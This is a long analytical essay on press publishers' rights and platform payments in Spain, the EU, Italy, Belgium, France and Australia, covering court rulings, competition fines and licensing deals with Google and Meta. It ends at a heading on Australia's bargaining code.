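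The law did not define "non-significant fragment", and the judge took it to mean a short passage that still gives the reader a rough idea of the article. In the examples he examined, Discover showed 67 to 75 characters of text below each headline, not counting spaces, and he held that these were loose words that conveyed nothing to the reader. He added that these snippets were about as long as the text under an ordinary search result, so CEDRO's reasoning would have made Google's search engine liable too.

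CEDRO had also prepared its case badly. Its main exhibit was a notary's set of 26 phone screenshots, and the judge could not establish from them that the lines came from the articles. It did not produce the two surveys behind the tariff, and it withdrew the expert who was to explain them. Google submitted a report by the consultancy Compass Lexecon, which persuaded the judge that the tariff was arbitrary. With this evidence, CEDRO might have lost even under a much clearer law.

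Google also argued that Spain had never notified the European Commission of the fee, the same objection that had defeated the German right. Spain had notified the Commission of an early draft of the bill in May 2013, before the fee was added. The Madrid court found no proof that the Commission had been left unaware of the addition. It also reasoned that the fee did not restrict the free movement of services, because Spain allowed the service and only charged for it, whereas Germany had let publishers forbid a service. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the judge's own account of the case, in which the fee had led Google to close a service.

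Even if CEDRO had won full payment of its invoices, the €1.11 million would have equaled only about 0.08% of the Spanish newspaper industry's 2019 revenue, which CNMC puts at €1.375 billion. The journalist Carlos del Castillo (2025) calls the amount the fee actually raised insignificant and describes the episode as a legislative victory on paper that turned into a strategic defeat.

There is less evidence about small Spanish aggregators than about Google. If Upday was the first to pay, in 2017, then any Spanish site that had shown excerpts in 2015 and 2016 had either stopped or owed CEDRO money. At €292 per million clicks, a small site would have owed very little. Uncertainty was probably the greater deterrent, since a site's owner could not know in 2015 what CEDRO would charge or which excerpts counted. Some sites carried on. Menéame, where users submit and vote on links, still reached 2%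 of Spanish internet users in a 2023 survey that CNMC cites.

Most of the Spanish failure had little to do with the age of the technology. Google News had existed for years, its function was well known, and the competition authority had explained the flaw before the law passed. Discover is different because Parliament wrote the clause for the aggregators of 2014, and within two years Google was delivering news in a form the drafters had not seen. If the law had defined how much text counts as a fragment, most of the Discover case would have been settled, for one side or the other, without a trial.

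### The return of Google News

On 4 November 2021 Spain replaced the fee with a publishers' right modelled on the EU's Article 15. Publishers may now grant or refuse permission themselves or through a collecting society, and they no longer have an unwaivable claim to payment. The new law also requires both sides to negotiate in good faith and forbids platforms from abusing a dominant position in the talks.

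Google News reopened in 2022, once Google could again agree terms with each publisher separately or leave out those with which it could not agree. Within about a year it was the most widely used aggregator in Spain, at 24% of internet users, with Discover second at 19%, according to the same 2023 survey. Its return to first place after more than seven years away is another sign that the exit did Google little harm.

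Individual licensing also brought back the old imbalance between Google and publishers. CEDRO had already complained to the competition authority in June 2021 that Google was imposing unfair terms on publishers in contracts for News Showcase, a service in which Google pays for selected articles. Google's services supplied 50% to 55% of all visits to Spanish news sites in 2022 and 2023, according to the authority, which may be why publishers found it hard to object.

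The authority closed the case in December 2025 without a finding of abuse, after Google made fourteen commitments that run for five years. Google must tell publishers how it calculates their payments and how much advertising revenue their content brings in (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2026, *CNMC closes competition proceedings against Google after accepting binding commitments*). Publishers can claim payment for use since November 2021. Google also agreed not to retaliate against publishers that reject its offer, for instance by making their articles less visible.

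## The EU's Article 15 and its uneven rollout

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive created a press publishers' right that member states had to write into their own law by 7 June 2021. When the EU adopted the directive, Germany's publishers' right had earned almost nothing, and Spain's compulsory fee had led Google to close Google News there. The EU still chose the German approach, an exclusive right that publishers may also license for free, and gave it a wider reach. Spain later adopted a right modelled on Article 15, which brought Google News back.

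### What Article 15 grants

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) gives press publishers established in a member state the right to decide whether online services may copy their publications and make them available to the public. A New York newspaper with no establishment in the EU does not have this right.

The right applies against information society service providers, the same broad class of online services that figured in the German notification case. Germany's 2013 right covered only search engines and similar services, but Article 15 names no product, so nobody has to decide whether a feed such as Google's Discover is an aggregator. The wording can also cover services that hardly existed in 2019. A Hungarian publisher's case has brought the question of whether it covers Google's chatbot before the EU's Court of Justice.

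The directive sets no test of originality or investment, so the limits of the right depend on its exclusions. The right does not cover private or non-commercial use by individuals, hyperlinks, or "individual words or very short extracts". A link preview with a headline, a photograph and a few lines of text may still need a licence, and the photograph may need a separate one from its owner, according to *Should Facebook pay newspapers?*, a note by the law firm Canella Camaiora.

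Protection lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication. An article published at any time in 2024 is therefore protected until the end of 2026. Press publications first published before 6 June 2019 are not covered.

Journalists and other authors must receive "an appropriate share" of what publishers earn from these uses. The directive gives no percentage.

### Copying the text or adding to it

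A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose the wording. Wolters Kluwer's *Comparative Report on the National Implementations of Articles 15 & 17* summarises a 2022 study of eleven countries, most of which copied the directive's phrase "very short extracts" without explaining it. Their courts will have to decide how short an extract must be, a question Germany left open in 2013.

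France and Italy tried to define "very short" extracts. In France, an extract does not qualify if it can replace the publication or spare readers from turning to it, and Italy's definition is similar. A French National Assembly report suggested that even a headline might then need a licence if it told readers enough. One study objected that only uninformative text would remain free, which would make online news hard to navigate.

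None of the eleven chose a limit in words or characters, although the German arbitration board had thought in 2015 that only a number would work. The 2022 study favours a test based on content as safer for freedom of information. That may be right for readers, but the test is awkward for platforms to apply. A platform would have to decide, millions of times a day, whether seventy characters were a vague introduction, which would be free to use, or contained the actual news, which might not be.

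Countries also differ on how much of a publisher's compensation goes to journalists. Italy gives them between 2% and 5%, and Germany gives them a third.

In February 2023, twenty months after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the European Commission took Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Poland and Portugal to court because they had not reported their measures for doing so (Ó Fathaigh, 2023, *European Commission refers 11 Member States to CJEU*). The delay concerned the whole directive, and Denmark already had rules on press publishers that the 2022 study could examine. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) found that member states defined press publications in much the same way but complied unevenly with the mandatory limits on the right.

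Some governments doubted that a right to refuse would get publishers paid, so they added duties for platforms. Italy's Article 43-bis requires a platform to negotiate, share the data needed to set a price, and keep the publisher's visibility in search results unchanged during the talks. A platform that withholds the data can be fined up to 1% of its turnover. If the talks fail, either side may ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, to set the compensation. Belgium, Czechia and Poland also involve a public authority in the negotiations and impose similar duties on platforms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy*, a 2026 commentary.

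Denmark put more weight on joint bargaining, and its publishers set up a single organisation to license their work. When publishers bargain together, a platform can no longer rely on replacing one publisher's news with another's, but this cannot make news as a whole worth more to the platform.

### How Italy sets a price

To calculate what a platform owes a publisher, AGCOM takes the platform's revenue from using the publisher's articles and subtracts what the publisher earns from readers the platform sends it, according to an excerpt from the regulation in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *I big tech non pagano informazione professionale a rischio*. The publisher then receives a percentage of the remainder. In July 2025, AGCOM set the compensation Meta owed the newspaper group GEDI for Facebook's use of its publications in 2022. AGCOM blacked out the amount in the public version of its decision,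 but Canella Camaiora reports that the percentage was 62%.

payment = 62% × (platform's revenue from the articles − publisher's revenue from the traffic)

The subtraction accounts for the platforms' main argument, since a publisher that gains a lot of traffic receives less. But the formula measures the revenue a platform earns from news, which can be much larger than the revenue it would lose without news.

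Suppose that the platform in the earlier example earns 14 from advertising beside news articles, and that the publisher earns 8 from the traffic. The formula gives 62% of the difference, or 3.72. If the platform dropped news, it would lose only 3, because most of its users would see advertisements beside other content instead, so dropping news would save it money. If its advertising revenue were 12 and the loss were still 3, the formula would give 2.48, and the platform would pay. A regulator can therefore apply a sensible formula correctly and still set a price that makes the platform drop news.

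Negotiations between Italian publishers and the platforms had never seriously begun, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, which blames mutual distrust and the platforms' reluctance. Meta challenged Italy's regulation before the administrative court of Lazio, which suspended it in December 2023.

### Meta v AGCOM

The Lazio court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the Italian system. According to Canella Camaiora, Meta complained that Italy had turned a right into a kind of news tax. On 12 May 2026, the Grand Chamber upheld the duties in principle, provided, as described earlier, that the publisher decides whether to license and that payment depends on use.

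Article 15 fully harmonises publishers' rights, so a member state may decide how publishers exercise them but may not redefine them. The Court called the rights "preventive", meaning that a platform needs a publisher's consent before using its content. A state cannot replace them with only a right to payment. Spain's 2014 fee would have failed this test on two grounds, because publishers could neither forbid the use of fragments nor waive the fee.

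The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had described the purpose of the right differently. In the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), he thought that a mere power to object would have hurt publishers more than platforms. He saw the right as a way to set the terms on which platforms actually use the press and to give publishers a fair share of the revenue. That view fits what happened to Axel Springer in 2014 better than the language of prevention does. But his conclusion was close to the Court's, since he too ruled out any duty to sign a contract or to pay without use.

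The CJEU justified the duties by the weak position of publishers. It said that only the platform knows how much it earns from their articles, so publishers cannot work out a fair price without its data. The visibility rule stops a platform from showing articles less during the talks, which could put pressure on publishers or hide how much the articles are worth.

These duties restrict the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Court noted that an obligation to sign contracts would be a substantial restriction, but that the Charter allows a broad range of public intervention in business (*CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment*, 2026, excerpted in the database of the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA). It weighed the restriction against intellectual property and the freedom and pluralism of the media, and found it justified, subject to the Lazio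 court's own assessment.

AGCOM's figure survived partly because it is weak. Di Giorgi (2026) explains in *Meta v. AGCOM* that it gives the parties a benchmark but doesn't bind them. After AGCOM announces a price, the publisher can still refuse the licence and the platform can still stop using the articles.

Early comments described the ruling as a victory for the media over Big Tech. The legal commentary *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* argues that this is mistaken, because the conditions limit the Italian system as much as they support it. Meta stressed that it owes nothing when it does not use press content, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Equo compenso gli editori vincono la loro battaglia contro Meta*. The Lazio court still has to decide whether the Italian rules meet the conditions.

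The judgment also left open whether Facebook itself uses an article that one of its users has posted, a question that could decide later cases. Szpunar thought it does, because Facebook's algorithms show posts to people who never searched for them, though he added that publishers cannot claim payment for articles they post themselves. If Facebook does not use articles its users post, the right will bring publishers little from social networks, however good the negotiation rules are.

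The other question is whether Italy's rules are unenforceable because, as Meta argued, Italy had not notified them to the European Commission as technical regulations. The same omission had made the German right unenforceable. The Court examined only Article 15 and the Charter, so the objection remains undecided. National laws that simply carry out a binding EU act do not need notification, so the risk is to the duties that Italy and others added, and countries that only copied Article 15 face little risk.

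### When a platform removes news

The visibility rule applies only to platforms that use a publisher's articles or intend to. Wolters Kluwer's commentary, which welcomes the judgment, notes that the Court did not address platforms that stop showing a publisher's content to get a free or cheap licence.

If a publisher asks Google for payment and Google removes the publisher's snippets the same afternoon, Google could argue that it no longer uses the articles and so has no duty to negotiate, disclose data or keep anything visible. The publisher could reply that Google still intends to use them, since it would restore the snippets at once if they were free. The publisher has the better argument, because the Court accepted the visibility rule as a protection against pressure during talks. The argument is much weaker against a platform that closes a news service for every publisher and keeps it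 closed for years, as Google did in Spain.

The ruling also restricts how governments can respond when platforms withdraw news. A member state could not introduce a charge like Australia's new one as its version of Article 15, because the payment is unrelated to use. It might be able to impose one as a tax under separate legislation, a question the Court had no reason to consider.

### What publishers received

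VG Media, by then renamed Corint Media, tried again under Germany's second right. It asked Google for €420 million for 2022, and Google offered €3.2 million a year. In October 2023 the two agreed on Google's figure as an interim payment while the patent office's arbitration board considered the proper price. That is more than a hundred times what VG Media earned from the old right in 2017, and less than 1% of what Corint Media asked for.

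Many large German publishers had meanwhile signed contracts for Google's News Showcase. Corint Media complained to the Federal Cartel Office, which examined whether these contracts made it harder for publishers to enforce their new right. The Office closed the case in December 2022 after Google changed its terms so that publishers could make separate claims under the right. Google also gave up its plan to include Showcase in its general search results.

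Showcase has spread beyond Germany. When Google launched the service in the Netherlands, it said it had agreements with more than 2,800 publications in about thirty countries. In Belgium, it signed the French-language press first and then the Flemish publishers DPG Media, Mediahuis and Roularta, according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish publishers reach licensing deal with Google for news articles*.

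In November 2026 the Flemish investigative site Apache reported, from an internal document, that Google was paying Mediahuis €40 million under one of these deals (Cochez 2026, *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google*). The money is spread over three years, and in return Mediahuis introduced Showcase in Belgium and the Netherlands, according to DaarDaar's French translation of the investigation, *Le groupe de presse Mediahuis a secrètement conclu un deal*. The document mentions similar deals with other publishers, above all DPG Media. Mediahuis had accepted a confidentiality clause, and its chief executive had been telling television audiences that the technology giants were the company's real competitors, without mentioning the agreement.

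Mediahuis replied that the €40 million covers only the use of its journalism in Showcase, but Cochez (2026) says in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* that the document contradicts this. According to Apache, the money compensates Mediahuis for AI bots that copy its articles without permission, and Showcase is largely a cover for this compensation.

Google pays Mediahuis about €13 million a year, four times what it agreed to pay all of Corint Media's members together. The comparison is rough because the payments cover different things, but it suggests that Google pays modestly for snippets and considerably more for a package that includes a new product and may also prevent disputes over AI. If Apache is correct, much of the Mediahuis money has little to do with the snippets that Article 15 was written for, although Article 15 may have strengthened Mediahuis's legal position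 in the talks.

The label also matters to journalists, because they are entitled to a share of what publishers earn when platforms use their publications. A publisher that books the money as payment for a technology partnership has a reason to argue that it owes them no share. Under the German one-third rule, €40 million would bring authors over €13 million, and under the Italian rule at most €2 million. Flemish journalists cannot check how the money is booked or what they are owed while the contracts are secret. Their union has called on the media companies to disclose their deals (Claessens, 2026, *Vlaamse Vereniging voor Journalisten eist transparantie over deals*).

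### Google's trial as a bargaining move

The Flemish deal came shortly after Google began the news-removal trial described earlier, which included Belgium. News Media Europe, a publishers' federation, called the trial unacceptable, and the Flemish journalists' union called it a power play, according to Belga. Neither the timing nor the criticism shows that the trial pushed publishers into signing. Google and Mediahuis probably needed more than a few weeks to agree on a three-year contract worth €40 million. Google would also have had little reason to pay so much if it had relied on the trial alone.

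The trial is hard to use as evidence for setting prices under AGCOM's method, because it measured what Google loses without news, whereas AGCOM would look at the revenue Google earns from articles while it shows them. Both measures can be accurate. A judge deciding what is fair may prefer AGCOM's number, but Google will use its own when it decides whether to stay.

The trial removed publishers all at once, so the result also suggests a limit on what they can gain by bargaining together. If Google loses little when every European newspaper disappears, a collecting society has little leverage even if it represents all of them.

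### What member states told the Council

In June 2025 Denmark, about to take over the presidency of the Council of the EU, asked the other governments what they had learned from Article 15 and whether the lessons applied to AI. Nineteen member states answered the questions about the press. The draft summary, the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), does not attribute answers to individual countries.

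A small majority of governments knew of licences under the right, and most of these were individual contracts, often on the platform's standard terms. One platform had agreements covering more than 5,000 press publications in 24 member states. The summary doesn't name it, but the description fits Google, which runs a separate licensing programme alongside Showcase. Eight governments knew of no agreements at all. One government reported that a single platform had signed contracts while others had not seriously engaged with publishers.

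Most of the governments had provided for collective licensing, but it had mostly not started. Some allow extended collective licences, which let a collecting society license the work of publishers that have not joined it. Several countries had such rules but no agreements, or no approved society. Two countries said that the platforms seemed uninterested. In one country, the culture ministry rejected the society's proposed tariffs, several publishers then withdrew, and the society asked for its authorisation to be revoked.

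This fits the bargaining example fairly well. A collective licence helps publishers act together, but nobody has to buy it. Google could sign standard contracts with thousands of publishers one at a time, so it had little reason to deal with an organisation set up to ask for more.

Most national mechanisms meant to help publishers could only mediate. One country lets its culture ministry set the price when talks fail, and the losing side can then go to court. Publishers' groups in several countries complained that platforms refused to share the data needed to calculate a fair payment. Italy's disclosure duty addresses this problem.

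Governments disagreed about the remedy. Some were open to final-offer arbitration, while others worried that it would be slow or too rigid. One wanted penalties for platforms that remove content during negotiations. One suggested replacing the publishers' right with tax-based subsidies for news, which would at least not depend on whether a platform stays.

### The Commission's review

The directive required the Commission to review it no sooner than 7 June 2026 and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. That date was less than a month after the Meta judgment, which clarified what national law may add but did not settle the questions of withdrawal or posts by users.

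Member states have made no common request for changes to Article 15. The Danish presidency's stocktaking paper of December 2025, *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (Council of the European Union, 2025), reported that about half of the governments that replied wanted no change for now, and the other half would consider it. The paper lists four possible changes: an EU arbitration mechanism, clearer definitions of the services and publications covered, a definition of "very short extracts", and a duty to disclose data.

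On AI, most governments wanted further action immediately. Three preferred to wait for the effects of the EU's AI Act, and the draft summary records the concern that legislation could become outdated as the technology changes. Article 15 gives that concern only limited support. Its coverage has aged well because it doesn't list specific services, and the phrase that still needs a definition was already unclear in Germany in 2013.

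A definition and a disclosure duty would make negotiations shorter and better informed, and arbitration might set a price when negotiations fail. None of the four changes would require a platform to keep showing news once it knew the price.

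## France, where the competition authority made Google negotiate

France was the first member state to write Article 15 into its own law, according to *Compte rendu n° 26* (2025), the minutes of a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Senators had filed a bill in September 2018, before the EU adopted the directive. Parliament passed the law on 24 July 2019, and it took effect on 24 October, more than a year and a half before the EU's deadline.

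The law explicitly protects news agencies as well as publishers, and it covers payment in more detail than the directive does. Payment is based on the direct and indirect revenue a platform earns from press content, or is a lump sum. It should reflect how much the publisher invests, how much the publisher contributes to political and general news, and how heavily the platform uses its articles. Platforms must also give publishers the data they need to work out a price, but the law named no regulator to enforce that duty.

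### Free licences again

In September 2019 Google announced that in France it would show snippets and pictures only for publishers that let it do so for free. For everyone else it would show only a headline and a link. Nearly all publishers agreed, because anyone who refused would lose snippets that competitors kept. Axel Springer had come back in 2014 for the same reason. The competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, later found that search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the visits that 32 French titles received from other sites.

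The magazine publishers' union complained to the authority in November 2019 (Blocman, 2024, *French competition authority fines Google EUR 250m for breaching obligations*). The newspaper publishers' alliance, APIG, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) also complained. Competition law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and the French authority can issue interim orders before it finishes a case. To do so, it only has to show that the conduct is likely to be an abuse and that the harm is serious and immediate.

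On 9 April 2020 the authority issued such an order against Google. It suspected Google of imposing unfair terms by setting a price of zero without negotiating or supplying data, and of discriminating by offering every publisher the same zero price however much their content differed. It also suspected Google of circumventing the law by turning publishers' freedom to license for nothing into a general rule of not paying. Germany's Cartel Office had looked at similar conduct in 2015 and accepted that legal risk justified it.

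The order required Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or agency that asked, to make an offer within three months, and to cover the period since the law took effect. During the talks, Google could not change how it displayed their articles or let the talks affect its other dealings with them. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order that October.

The display rule probably mattered most. Google had ended the German dispute by cutting snippets, and the order barred it from doing so again during the talks. The order did not require Google to accept any particular price.

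### From fine to commitments

In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying the order. Google had steered the talks towards Showcase and treated payment for existing snippets as a minor part of that package. It had tried to leave out news agencies and many magazines, and to count only a narrow part of its advertising revenue. It had also handed over data late and incomplete. Disobeying an order is much easier to prove than abusing a dominant position, so the authority could punish Google without first settling the main case.

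In June 2022 the French competition authority closed its case against Google by making seven commitments from the company binding for five years, a procedure that ends without a finding of abuse. Google promised to give publishers the data behind its offers, to make an offer within three months, and to keep the talks from affecting how it displayed their articles or its other business with them. An independent trustee would monitor Google's conduct, and if the talks failed, a publisher could ask arbitrators to set the payment.

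On 15 March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking four of the seven commitments and failing to cooperate with the trustee, according to CAIDP's *French Competition Authority Fines Google €250M for Breaching Commitments*. Google did not contest the facts and said it had settled because it was time to move on, Reuters reported in *French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine* (2024).

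### What the authority found about Bard

Part of the 2024 fine concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in France in July 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Google had trained the model behind Bard on articles from publishers and agencies without telling them. Until it introduced a separate setting at the end of September 2023, Google also gave them no technical way to keep their articles out of Bard without blocking Google altogether, including search. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*, this obstructed their ability to negotiate payment.

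The authority did not decide whether Google infringed the press publishers' right by training Bard on their articles or using them in Bard's answers. MediaLaws' *Google vs publishers* explains that the authority examined only whether Google had broken its commitments. It focused on the first, which concerns negotiating in good faith, and the sixth, which concerns keeping negotiations separate from Google's other dealings with publishers. A publisher therefore can't cite the decision as proof that an AI company needs a licence.

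Google made these promises thirteen months before Bard reached France. They still applied to the chatbot because they dealt with how Google negotiates rather than with a particular product.

### Who was paid

Google and APIG reached the first large agreement in January 2021, nine months after the interim order. The following month Reuters reported, from leaked documents, that Google would pay 121 newspapers in APIG $76 million over three years. *Le Monde* would get $1.3 million a year and a small local paper, *La Voix de la Haute Marne*, $13,741. The two sides then froze the deal while they waited for the authority's decision, and signed a new one in 2022. In November 2021, four months after the €500 million fine, AFP signed a five-year contract with Google for an undisclosed sum.

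Senator Michel Laugier's report on a recent reform of the law, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (2026), gives Google's own count of more than 500 agreements with some 280 publishers and agencies. Google renewed its agreements with APIG and with the collecting society DVP in 2025. It told Laugier that it pays the French press about as much each year as the state does in direct aid. Neither side publishes the amounts, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

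DVP publishes its total, which was €21.4 million in 2025 and €56.3 million over three years. Its members make up about 55% of the publishing market. The 2025 figure averages about €23,000 for each of DVP's 919 publications and equals little more than 1% of the French press's €1.6 billion in advertising revenue that year. Total payments to the French press are higher, because *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and others signed separately.

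### The journalists' share

French law entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share and leaves the percentage to collective bargaining. If bargaining fails, a special commission decides. Laugier reports that the commission set the share at 18% for the regional newspaper group Ebra and the free daily *20 Minutes*, and at 25% for the regional daily *Sud Ouest*. *Le Monde* had agreed on 25% with its staff in 2024. These rates fall between Italy's and Germany's.

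Each person's share can still be tiny. If an average DVP publication received €23,000 and passed on 25%, each member of a newsroom of twenty would get less than €300 for the year.

According to AFP's *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient* (2026), the journalists' union SNJ complained in November 2026 that many journalists had not yet received a single euro, and blamed the publishers. Unions were also negotiating without knowing how much money there was to share, because the contracts with platforms are confidential. The journalists' complaint about this was similar to the one publishers had made for years, that Google would not disclose what it earned from their articles.

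### Meta's falling offer

Meta signed a framework agreement with APIG in December 2021, before any French authority had ordered it to negotiate. Most of the money paid for Facebook News, a tab of selected articles, and a smaller part paid for the previews that appear when someone shares a link. Meta closed the tab in France in December 2023, and when the contract ran out its offer fell from about €20 million to about €4 million, according to press reports that Laugier cites. From 1 February 2025, APIG's members received nothing from Meta.

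The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01* (2026) describes how Meta worked out its first offers. For two weeks in 2024 it replaced the previews on Facebook with plain blue links for a sample of French users, and measured how far the number of sessions fell. It then calculated:

base payment = fall in sessions × Facebook's French revenue × share of news-link value that comes from users' posts × APIG's share of the press

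The published version leaves out the numbers. As an invented example, a 1% fall, revenue of €1 billion, a 30% share for users' posts and a 50% share for APIG would give €1.5 million. Meta offered publishers the full base payment plus some supplements.

Meta's formula starts from what the company would lose without previews, as Google's news-removal trial did, whereas French law, like the Italian regulator's method, starts from what the platform earns from press content. Meta also left out articles that publishers post on Facebook themselves, arguing that its terms of service already give it a free licence for those. That argument was reasonable, since the Advocate General in the Italian dispute took a similar view.

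APIG could check Meta's calculations but not the assumptions behind them. It waited more than nine months for basic figures such as Facebook's French revenue, and received them only as ranges. On 8 July 2026 the authority found that Meta had probably imposed unfair terms and circumvented the 2019 law. It ordered Meta to resume talks with APIG and DVP and to hand over the necessary information within 15 days, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals on 29 October. Meta said it was disappointed but would continue to comply, according to Reuters' *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026).

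### X, Microsoft and LinkedIn

Competition law of this kind applies only to dominant companies. Meta argued that it was a marginal distributor of news, but the authority rejected this because it looked at personal social networks as a whole. X would be hard to call dominant in any comparable market. Publishers instead took X and Microsoft's LinkedIn to the ordinary courts. AFP reported in November 2026 that cases against X, LinkedIn and Microsoft were still under way.

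These companies argue that they only host what users share. Laugier replies that French law makes no such distinction, though the EU's Court of Justice has left open whether a network itself "uses" an article that a user posts.

The rulings so far have mostly been about data. In May 2024, a Paris court ordered X to give publishers information about its use of their articles. In early 2026, Laugier reports, a court ordered X to pay AFP €170,000 and set a penalty of €30,000 a day, for up to a year, if X didn't give its data to the *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro* groups. The penalty could reach almost €11 million, which may persuade X to hand over the data. The €170,000 would cover less than 2% of the €10 million to €12 million a year that AFP was planning to save.

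### Was it competition law or copyright?

Laugier concludes that the 2019 law had an effect mainly because of the competition authority. In Google's case, the timing strongly supports this. The copyright law did not change between late 2019, when publishers licensed their snippets for free, and 2021, when Google signed contracts worth millions. In between, the authority issued its order and the courts upheld it.

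The press publishers' right was still necessary. Without it, Google could have shown much of the same material without a licence, and there would have been no law to circumvent. But Germany also had such a right, and its competition office had not acted against Google. A right and a dominant platform were therefore not enough. France also had an authority willing to treat a price of zero as suspicious, and a law that described how to determine a price.

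Some evidence suggests that platforms will pay publishers without being fined or ordered to. Google has licences in most EU countries, including many where no authority has fined it, and Meta paid French publishers for three years without an order. But Meta signed five months after Google's €500 million fine, and most of what it paid was for a product it had chosen to run. After that product ended, Meta's offer fell by about four fifths. The French precedent may also have influenced Google in other countries, though I would not put much weight on that without evidence from the negotiations.

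A comparison with Germany suggests that enforcement also affected how much publishers received. Google agreed to pay members of Germany's Corint Media €3.2 million a year for now, while France's DVP collected nearly seven times as much in 2025. The figures are not fully comparable, since DVP's may include other platforms and each society represents a different part of its national press. Still, the gap is large and France is the smaller country, which makes the French authority's influence plausible.

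Enforcement was slow and expensive for everyone. The €750 million in fines, thirteen times what DVP collected in three years, went to the state, and the press received none of it.

### The law of November 2026

In January 2025 Erwan Balanant, a member of parliament, filed a bill to give publishers a faster route. The bill originally made the competition authority the arbitrator, but the Assemblée nationale's committee chose Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online platforms, which can act without first showing that a company is dominant. The new procedure can therefore cover X as well as Google.

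Parliament adopted the law on 19 November 2026. Arcom can order a platform to disclose data and fine it up to 1% of worldwide turnover if it refuses. Arcom can also set the payment itself (Boero 2026, *Droits voisins*). A platform may not make a publisher's articles less visible during negotiations. Under the version that Laugier's committee approved in June, a publisher could go to Arcom if the platform had not supplied the data within thirty days, or if three months of talks had not produced a price. In a price dispute, Arcom would have two months to choose one side's offer or set its own figure. Publishers would have to tell journalists' organisations how much they had received, but parliament dropped a proposal to guarantee journalists at least 25%.

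The government notified the bill to the European Commission on 19 June 2026 and had to wait until 22 September, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026). Notifying the bill removes the objection that defeated Germany's first publishers' right. The law appeared in the official gazette on 27 November, Satellifacts reported, so it is too early to know how it works in practice.

Laugier believes the Court of Justice's ruling on Italy makes the French procedure safe. He is probably right about the data and visibility rules. The pricing rule is less certain, because Italy's regulator sets a benchmark that binds neither side, whereas under the committee's version Arcom's figure would take effect even during an appeal. A platform that stops using the articles should still owe nothing for the future. Arcom will need staff who can examine Google's accounts, and APIG's president, Marc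 Feuillée, told AFP that the staffing depends on the 2027 budget.

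## Australia's 2021 bargaining code

Australia put a duty to negotiate directly into its competition law, with effect from 3 March 2021, without changing copyright law. In France, publishers had a copyright law but needed the competition authority to make Google negotiate under it.

In December 2017, the Australian government asked the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) how digital platforms were affecting the media and advertising markets. The ACCC reported in July 2019 that Google and Facebook had become unavoidable trading partners for news businesses. According to the Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), the ACCC recommended codes of conduct that the platforms would draft themselves, and did not propose compulsory arbitration over payment as an immediate step. The government first asked for voluntary codes. In April 2020, it decided to impose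 a code because the pandemic was cutting advertising revenue and the ACCC saw little progress on payment.

### Competition law instead of copyright

The ACCC's argument was about bargaining power. The Australian Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 48, 2020–21* quotes its chair as saying that without a code the platforms would go on offering take-it-or-leave-it terms. That problem is the same whether a platform shows a paragraph or only a headline, so Australia never had to decide how long a snippet may be. Under the code, a service makes news available if it reproduces an article, shows an extract or links to it, whereas Article 15 exempts links.

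Competition law had other advantages. Publishers that negotiate together can break the rules against cartels, so Parliament expressly authorised them to bargain collectively. The government also didn't have to show that a platform had probably abused its position, which the French authority had to do before issuing its orders.

In exchange, Australian publishers got no right of their own. A German publisher can sue any online service that uses its articles without a licence, whereas an Australian publisher could demand nothing from a platform under the code until the government had named that platform.

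### From designation to arbitration

Under the Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), the Treasurer decides which platform companies to designate. The Treasurer must consider whether there is a significant imbalance of bargaining power between the company and Australian news businesses, and whether the company has already made a significant contribution to the news industry through agreements. The Treasurer must also give the company 30 days' notice before designating it.

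News businesses register separately with the media regulator, ACMA, and need annual revenue above A$150,000. Their outlets must operate mainly in Australia for Australian audiences, follow recognised professional standards and be independent of the people they report on. The outlets' primary purpose must be to produce "core news", meaning coverage of public affairs and other events of public significance. A registered business can bargain over a broader category, "covered news", which includes sports and entertainment reporting because many publishers use it to pay for their other journalism.

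Designation imposes some duties on a platform even if no publisher asks for money. The platform must give registered news businesses 14 days' notice of any algorithm change that is meant to alter how it distributes content and would significantly affect the traffic it sends to their news. The explanatory memorandum suggests a threshold of about 20% for a significant effect. It also excludes changes that are designed and made almost entirely by machine learning. That exception was probably minor in 2021, but a platform has to give less notice the more it lets its ranking system adjust itself.

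The code also bars platforms from treating news businesses differently because they have registered, asked to bargain or received payment. This rule would have stopped Google from cutting snippets as it did in Germany in 2014, but it does not stop a platform from removing all news.

Once a registered news business asks to bargain, both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they have no agreement after three months, they go to mediation, normally for up to two more months. Only the news business can then start arbitration. Each side may ask the other once for information, and each submits a final offer of no more than 30 pages. The panel, usually three people, has 35 business days to decide after it receives the last submissions. A publisher that went through every stage could wait eight months or more for a payment figure, which would then cover two years.

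The maximum penalty for refusing to bargain in good faith, discriminating or ignoring the panel's decision is A$10 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If a court cannot work out the benefit, the maximum is A$10 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Australia, whichever is greater.

### What a panel would have decided

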